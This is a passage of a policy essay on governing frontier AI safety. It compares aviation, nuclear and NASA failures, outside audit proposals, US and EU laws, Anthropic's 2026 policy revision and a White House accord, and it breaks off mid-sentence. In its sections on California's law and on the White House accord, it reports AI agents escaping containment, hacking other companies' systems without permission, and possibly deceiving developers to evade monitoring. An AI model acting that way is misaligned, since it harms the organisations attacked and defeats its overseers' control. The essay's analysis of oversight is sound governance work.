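The evidence that other organisations can adopt these principles is suggestive but thin. Weick and Sutcliffe drew them from organisations that were already reliable. Many hospitals have since tried to copy them, and one group in Iowa reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years, but the count depended on staff reporting events and on managers deciding which ones departed from the normal standard of care. Normal accident theory is more pessimistic, and holds that complex organisations running dangerous technology will eventually fail however well people manage them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both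 theories and thought neither fully explained the accident.

### Whether this carries over to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI. The title combines AUC, a common measure of model performance, with *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue that AI developers treat good scores and tidy documentation as if these were safety, although the harm a model does also depends on who uses it, for what, and under what pressure. They think records of how a company built and tested a model are necessary but no "talisman", and that a lot of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none.

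They are just as sceptical that managers can create a safety culture by ordering one. A company might appoint an official critic, for example, but experiments have found that devil's advocates have limited effect when their colleagues know the dissent is only a procedure. A critic who lacks independence, information or any influence over the decision gives only the appearance of scrutiny.

Most of their evidence comes from accidents in other industries, with AI cases as parallels. They also reject the focus on catastrophes from hypothetical future AI, the subject of many frontier safety frameworks. Their points about organisations could still apply to those risks, but they don't argue this.

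A more basic objection is that AI research may not resemble work on an aircraft carrier. A carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times, and a mistake usually shows up within seconds. Pilots can rehearse an engine failure in a simulator, and a checklist works because people understand the task well enough to list the steps. AI researchers are often doing something for the first time, and a flaw in a model may not show up for months. If a company imports expensive routines that don't fit its work, staff will probably follow them mechanically, then start skipping steps and find that nothing bad happens. The safety programme would then itself cause normalization of deviance. This objection applies to detailed written procedures at least as much as to the culture meant to replace them.

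Some habits, such as reporting near misses without fear of blame and rehearsing for incidents, should transfer fairly well to AI development. Deference to expertise is harder to transfer. The person who knows most about making a model capable may have thought very little about how it could do harm, so the company has to decide in advance whose expertise counts for which decision, and only management can enforce that choice.

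Kroll and colleagues give a working example from the software industry. Many large technology companies practise "site reliability engineering", in which engineers and managers agree on an "error budget" for a service. If the target is to be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A team that uses up its minutes stops launching new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually override this, but the culture discourages it, and they have to explain their decision in a written review. The engineers win these arguments because senior managers committed to the rule before any particular launch was at stake. Kroll and colleagues say much the same about safety concerns in general, arguing that what matters is whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat them as decisive.

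This is very close to the argument for management approval. It also works in unusually easy conditions, because downtime costs the company money, while a model that helps a stranger commit a crime may cost its developer nothing.

### What the inquiries recommended

Supporters of management approval can reply that the inquiries themselves wanted clearer accountability at the top. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by their posts, including two successive heads of defence logistics, who had presided over years of cuts while their organisation tried to reduce its costs by a fifth. He recommended naming "duty holders" at three levels in each service to answer for the safety of its aircraft. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* also lists his recommendation that letters delegating authority must make clear that the delegator remains responsible. Haddon-Cave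 wanted to keep safety cases, which he later called "invaluable", but to rename them "risk cases", shorten them and have front-line staff help write them.

The other two inquiries support the same conclusion. The Columbia board wanted an independent safety function with the authority to stop a launch. NASA had set up a safety office after Challenger, but its head lacked direct authority, and safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were meant to check. *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses* (Foley, 2007) reported that the Baker Panel blamed BP's leadership, including its chief executive, Lord Browne. According to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*, the panel asked for an independent monitor to report to BP's board for five years, and for the board to publish its progress.

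This is a good reply to anyone who wants culture instead of management, but it is a weaker defense of signatures, since the Nimrod safety case had several. Britain's reforms also had mixed results. By 2012, the military had duty holders and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), but the MAA External Audit Panel found that the regulator had never been fully staffed and that its first surge of rules had created a "bow wave" of work for those who had to follow them. In its later manual, the MAA admitted that safety cases were still too often a store of evidence with no argument connecting it.

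The other reply is that culture is very hard for outsiders to inspect. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that this "did not reflect reality", but only through a major investigation after seven deaths. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* says that the Baker Panel gave an "unprecedented insight" into BP's culture, but the panel had BP's funding and cooperation, and 15 people had already died. No regulator could examine every company that thoroughly each year. There are scales for rating safety culture, but a company that knows the questions can coach its staff on the answers.

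A written claim is easier to check. The Nimrod safety case listed fire protection in a particular compartment, and anyone who had checked the compartment against the document would have seen that there was none.

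## The case for auditors and regulators outside the company

Anyone could have checked the Nimrod's compartment against its safety case, but nobody with a reason to find a mistake did. Advocates of outside auditors and regulators think this is typical. A manager whose pay or reputation depends on a release has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, and can do so without being dishonest. Advocates therefore don't want that manager to make the final judgment on whether the release is safe.

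They also point out that when a company publishes a procedure and announces that its chief executive approved it, customers and governments can't tell whether the chief executive spent a week or thirty seconds on the decision. At the imaginary company in the first section, a reviewer signed one result two days after the launch. Internal audit reported this to the board, but nobody outside the company would have known.

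### The 737 MAX: Boeing employees approving Boeing's work

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

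The FAA had certified the MAX largely by relying on Boeing. US law lets the agency delegate certification work because it has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, some Boeing employees act on the agency's behalf. Boeing first submits plans for showing that each system meets the rules, and the FAA chooses which plans to review itself and delegates the rest. For a delegated plan, these employees examine the analyses and test results and make the official finding that the system complies. On the MAX, the FAA at first kept much of this work but later delegated most of it, including the approval of MCAS.

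Authorised employees owed the FAA honest findings but depended on Boeing for their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published its final report on the MAX in September 2020, obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, during the plane's certification. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

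Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient plane. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that authorised employees knew about this test and did not tell the FAA.

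Some of the failures were the FAA's. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful late in development, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

This is strong evidence against letting a company's employees stand in for its regulator. It is weaker evidence for outside approval in general, because an outside regulator did approve the MAX, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules.

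Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each authorised employee individually and give them an adviser at the agency whom they can contact directly. The Act makes it illegal for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must itself review the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and their employees gained whistleblower protection. The Act also told the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems, so it strengthened both management's duties and the outside check.

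The results are mixed so far. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its authorised unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. In January 2024, a fuselage panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

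### Fukushima: a regulator too close to the industry

Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach about 15 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand, but had not built defences against one that high. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath its formal compliance procedures. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO, and Japan replaced the agency in 2012.

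Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator had procedures, but it lacked people who would gain something, or at least lose nothing, by asking TEPCO about the tsunami risk.

### What auditors would examine at an AI company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for outside audits of AI companies. It proposes that private auditors, under public supervision, check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of its 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the idea, though they are unusually frank about its problems.

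The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended system behavior; theft of models or data; and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. They would look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a company might have a well-guarded public chatbot while its own researchers use a much less restricted version. It might also switch on a new tool a week after the audit, or protect its public service well but its stored weights badly.

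Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Governance covers who decides on a release, how staff write safety documents, what incentives the writers have and whether people cut corners. An auditor who knows this can judge how far to trust the safety documents.

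Auditors would have access to internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and versions of the model with the safeguards removed, and they would be able to interview staff. To protect secrets, they could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, much as outside teams do before a merger. The company should not be able to watch the tests or train its models on them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

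How much confidence an audit deserves depends on how hard the auditors looked, so the proposal grades audits by "AI Assurance Level":

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through its normal interface, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
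| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, release and incident records, staff from across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware |
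| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections, with several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are rough estimates. The authors recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year but level 4 was not yet feasible. Level 4 is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

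An audit needs to be at least level 2 to check whether management approval is real. At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them about its processes. At level 2, they read release checklists, records of decisions and logs of concerns that staff raised, and ask people in different departments what happened. They would have a fair chance of noticing an approval signed two days after a launch, though they could miss it if they sampled a different release.

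Each audit finding would state the model version, safeguards and other conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if these changed materially. The board and relevant executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair.

### Who counts as independent

Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to reassure outsiders. They say a lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company, and other team members should disclose any they own. Audit firms should avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue, and should keep auditing separate from consulting. People should wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Payment must never depend on the audit's result, and at level 3 it must come from someone other than the audited company.

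A separate body would check the auditors' work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors. Congress created that board after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body could repeat an audit to see whether a second team reached the same conclusion, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### What the law requires so far

Laws in Europe and the United States give outsiders some of this information and some power to act on it. These laws differ most in how much they require of managers.

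| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Commission able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026; Code voluntary | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Written framework | Full version goes to the Commission | Public, with some redactions allowed | Public and "in detail", with some redactions allowed |
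| Named responsibility | Separate executives for managing and monitoring risk | No executive specified | Three contacts for official questions |
| Management body | A board committee or independent body oversees risk | Directors see staff safety disclosures every quarter | No specific duty |
| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators, if the company can find qualified ones | Company describes how it uses third parties | Company describes how it uses third parties |
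| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The European Code is the only one of the three that deals seriously with management bodies. Besides the split between executives described in the first section, it asks companies to make someone responsible for assurance, such as a head of internal audit who reports to the board. Signatories must also give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model. Brundage and colleagues list Meta and the Chinese developers among the companies that hadn't signed when they wrote.

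The fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code itself. The Act also gives the Commission powers that an auditor wouldn't have, to demand access to a model to evaluate it and to order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

California relies more on publicity. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. According to AGORA's copy of the law, large developers must also give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses, so directors can't easily claim that nobody told them. But the law doesn't require directors to approve anything, and only the state's attorney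 general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.01% of revenue, compared with 3% in Europe.

New York's law started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that this version lacked "adequate specificity" and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

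New York kept some features of its own. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. They must file a statement listing their main owners, renew it every two years and pay for the office that enforces the law. That office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, can write further rules. The three contact people only have to receive questions from officials. Unlike aviation's accountable executive, they don't have to control any money or staff.

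The federal government could challenge or override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and California's law, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to learn before regulating further. Companies know most about the technology, so the state lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose what they do and gives public bodies some means of checking it. The report calls this a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have followed. It also says that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

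The second problem mattered in 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. Even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that counts only if it materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe. Aviation safety engineers learn a great deal from near misses, but a law with this threshold won't require companies to report most near misses in AI.

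California has since moved towards outside audits. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on the subject. One, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved verifiers whom companies may choose to hire, and a court can consider their audits if someone later sues. Another, AB 1405, sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither bill requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Moses adds that Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to make verification mandatory and place auditors inside companies.

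### Auditors who want to be hired again

One objection to outside auditors is that a company that pays its auditor can hire a friendlier one next year. A fixed fee doesn't solve this, because the auditor still wants the next contract. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020. An AI assessor who publishes something embarrassing may also lose access to the company's future models.

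Changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned pollution auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The effect might be smaller at AI companies, because a judgement about a company's safety culture is much harder to recheck than a smokestack reading. But the experiment suggests that false audits are partly a problem of incentives, which governments can change.

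Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay for audits, but they don't recommend a particular model because they think the evidence is still too limited. They wanted to see progress on this by the end of 2026.

### Too few experts

The same paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. Many others who know enough to do this work have worked for the companies or own shares in them. There are also so few frontier developers that an audit firm would struggle to keep each client's share of its fees below 10% or 15%, the usual limits in other fields.

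The paper proposes combining specialists under a lead auditor, training academics and having recent company employees do narrow technical tasks. It suggests this could supply enough people for audits at the lower levels. That is plausible, but the FAA delegated work to Boeing because it had too few engineers of its own, and an AI regulator would be tempted to rely on companies' engineers for the same reason from the start.

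### Capture

Companies can also influence the outsiders who are supposed to check them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. People in the field also change employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. An official who may soon want a job at a company has a reason to treat it leniently, although none of this is improper and regulators need people who understand the industry.

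Using several checkers makes capture harder, because private auditors, a public body that inspects their work and regulators in more than one country would all have to go easy on the same company. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving people from outside both AI and auditing a significant share of the seats on the supervising body's board. Randomised workplace inspections, discussed in a later section, suggest that good inspection is worth the trouble in other industries.

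### Passing the audit instead of being safe

Finally, companies may aim only to pass the audit. Once they know which tests auditors use, they can improve their scores without reducing the danger. Written standards can also fall behind, because they take years to revise and models change in months. The public may also read too much into a pass, as it often does with financial audits, which don't rule out fraud.

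The proposed remedy is to set fixed goals but let auditors choose their own tests, keep some of them secret and follow up anything suspicious, as security specialists do when a company hires them to break into its network. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the speed of change, and argues that governments should start with compulsory transparency because detailed rules can't keep up.

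A harder problem is what standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards, so auditors would often be checking a company against its own policy. They could truthfully report that managers had approved a procedure and everyone had followed it, even if the procedure was weak. SB 53 makes this worse in one respect, because fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Auditors can find out whether an approval was real, but until someone outside the company sets a standard, the company still decides most of what its procedures require.

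## The case for company discretion and voluntary commitments

Many people at AI companies, and some outside them, accept that advanced AI could be very dangerous but doubt that rules written now will still make sense in two years. For the time being, they want companies to make the decisions about safety procedures and be free to correct their mistakes.

A rule such as "stop if the model can help someone make a biological weapon" is hard to apply if even a long experiment can't settle whether the model can. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either, because a model that answers questions well may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the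 results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

Rules also go out of date. When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, language models were mostly for chatting, but now they browse the web, run code and operate computers. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company first required a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed this to six months because it found that the schedule made teams put frequent testing ahead of other work. It also decided against having its board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. This counts against requiring senior people to approve every procedure, although a board could still approve the standard that the tests are meant to check.

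Supporters add that developers know their own systems best. President Trump has similarly said that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. But the people in a company who understand a danger may not make the decisions. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to let their staff design the tests, but a weaker reason to let executives alone decide what to do about the results.

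The last argument is that a company may fall behind its competitors if it stops to make its model safer and they don't. Anthropic relied heavily on this argument when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic described the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

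| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Safeguards for future models | Set for two levels of capability ahead, though only loosely for the higher one | Set for the next level only |
| Protecting model weights from other countries' governments | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
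| First threshold for AI that does AI research | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic does at that threshold | Makes a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursues goals in its published roadmap |

The old promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic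 did not lower any existing protection in 2026. For example, it still has filters that block help with biological weapons.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

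Anthropic also thinks one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cites the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is currently impossible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be providing this help by the time models became this capable, but says US policy has moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. It could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but says that would have defeated the purpose of its own policy.

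Williams and Freund give another reason, probably the strongest. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. The new policy lets Anthropic say that a model is dangerous without having to pause.

However, Anthropic also says the old requirements worked. They led it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and it put the full set of safeguards for that level in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This is evidence for rules that a company can't easily drop, at least when it knows how to comply with them.

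### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic hopes to keep some of that pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it describes as ambitious but achievable. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Another is to get better at breaking its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding weaknesses. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

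It has also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The reports always cover internal models that do large-scale research entirely by themselves. Each report must describe how a model could cause harm, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

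Senior management still has to approve these reports. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report too. The most senior review therefore applies to the argument a company under pressure is most likely to misuse.

### What the critics say

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, and an actual pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. There won't be the same reaction if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high and then justifies the release. Other companies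 may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the new reports.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An independent review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations for such reviews. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could help create such organisations, and could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

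Williams and Freund support the revision on balance because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think admitting the problem was better than keeping the promise on paper and later using the escape clause. This is reasonable, but it is also an argument for outside rules. If no company can be careful alone, someone has to bind them all at once. Williams and Freund say that by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

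The new policy says Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every close competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, though Anthropic could still choose to delay then. Anthropic thinks pausing alone in such a race would do harm, but this is also when people outside the company have most to worry about.

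### The White House accord

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a short voluntary agreement at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits. The accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed some with a government task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. (SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns.)

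| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and ensure they don't hack other systems | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
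| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This resembles the three-lines model, with an outside auditor as a full layer, and it gives the board committee the direct source of information that Schuett wanted. It could be an improvement for companies that had no internal checking team.

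The accord has no penalties and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without being audited. The promise about the board committee is even weaker, since the White House statement says only that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

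The content of the controls is also vague. The companies agreed to monitor "critical areas", but these had not been fully defined when they set the deadlines, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). An auditor hired on 31 December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards to audit against. The auditor then assesses only whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are adequate. None of the four layers requires a named executive to approve a release or gives anyone the power to stop one.

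Some signatories see it as a first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for later laws, as did a similar set of promises from 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says that companies intended those promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. More than three years later, there is no such federal law.

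A blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sees little value in the framework without legal force. Duball quotes Pascal as saying that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

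### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a body that would write common rules. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in July 2026. He says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because skilled staff and large-scale tests are expensive.

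The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Common standards would let auditors check a company against something other than its own policy. They would also help with the competition problem, because a company that followed them would know that its main rivals had agreed to do the same.

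The companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, but the comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. FINRA is a private body, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies have not said what their body could do to a member that broke its rules. They wanted federal oversight, but the White House's draft order did not win enough support within the administration. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they now plan to go ahead without that oversight and hope to launch by early 2027.

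Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not settled which developers their planned AI safety organisation would cover. According to a Chinese-language report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. If so, the three founders would still face competitors that hadn't agreed to anything. Members of the working group also disagree about whether the organisation should test models itself or leave that to the government's testing centre.

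Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that large companies will use safety standards to shut them out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Established companies sometimes write standards that only they can afford to meet. Publishing the reasons for each standard and giving outsiders seats on the board would help, but both steps would be voluntary.

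### Telling learning from slippage

Anthropic doubled the interval between full rounds of tests in 2024, possibly to correct a bad rule. A company that just wanted to test less would have made the same change, so an outsider can't tell from the new rule alone which reason applied.

Suppose the imaginary company from the first section raises its limit on a set of weapons-related tasks from 20% to 35% after a model scores 31%. Its reason might be a laboratory study it ran, in which novices using a model with that score did no better than novices using a web search. In that case, the old limit was too strict. Or a rival might have released a model that scores 40%, and the head of product might have argued that holding back no longer made sense. Raising the limit could still be the right decision, but the company would have learned nothing about whether its own model is dangerous. Either way,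 it could publicly say the change reflects its "latest understanding".

Discretion helps people learn if they find out soon afterwards when they were wrong. A company that relaxes a rule about catastrophic risk will probably see nothing happen, whether or not the decision was wise, just as NASA's shuttles survived foam strikes on many flights before one led to the loss of Columbia. The company's reasons at the time therefore matter more in judging the decision than a year without an accident.

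Anthropic's 2026 revision contains changes of both sorts. The company openly announced the end of the pause commitment and gave its reasons, which were mostly about competition, cost and ambiguous tests. It did not claim that powerful models had turned out to be less dangerous than it had thought. The change lowered the standard, but anyone could see it and argue about it.

Other changes were easier to miss. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. They suggest it may have decided that these were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That may be correct, but by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. An explanation would have shown readers what the company's experts thought about hacking in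 February. The footnote with the escape clause was also easy to miss, and many people still believed that the pause was binding. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, has found vague or weakened commitments elsewhere, as a later section explains.

An outsider would need a few records to judge a change:

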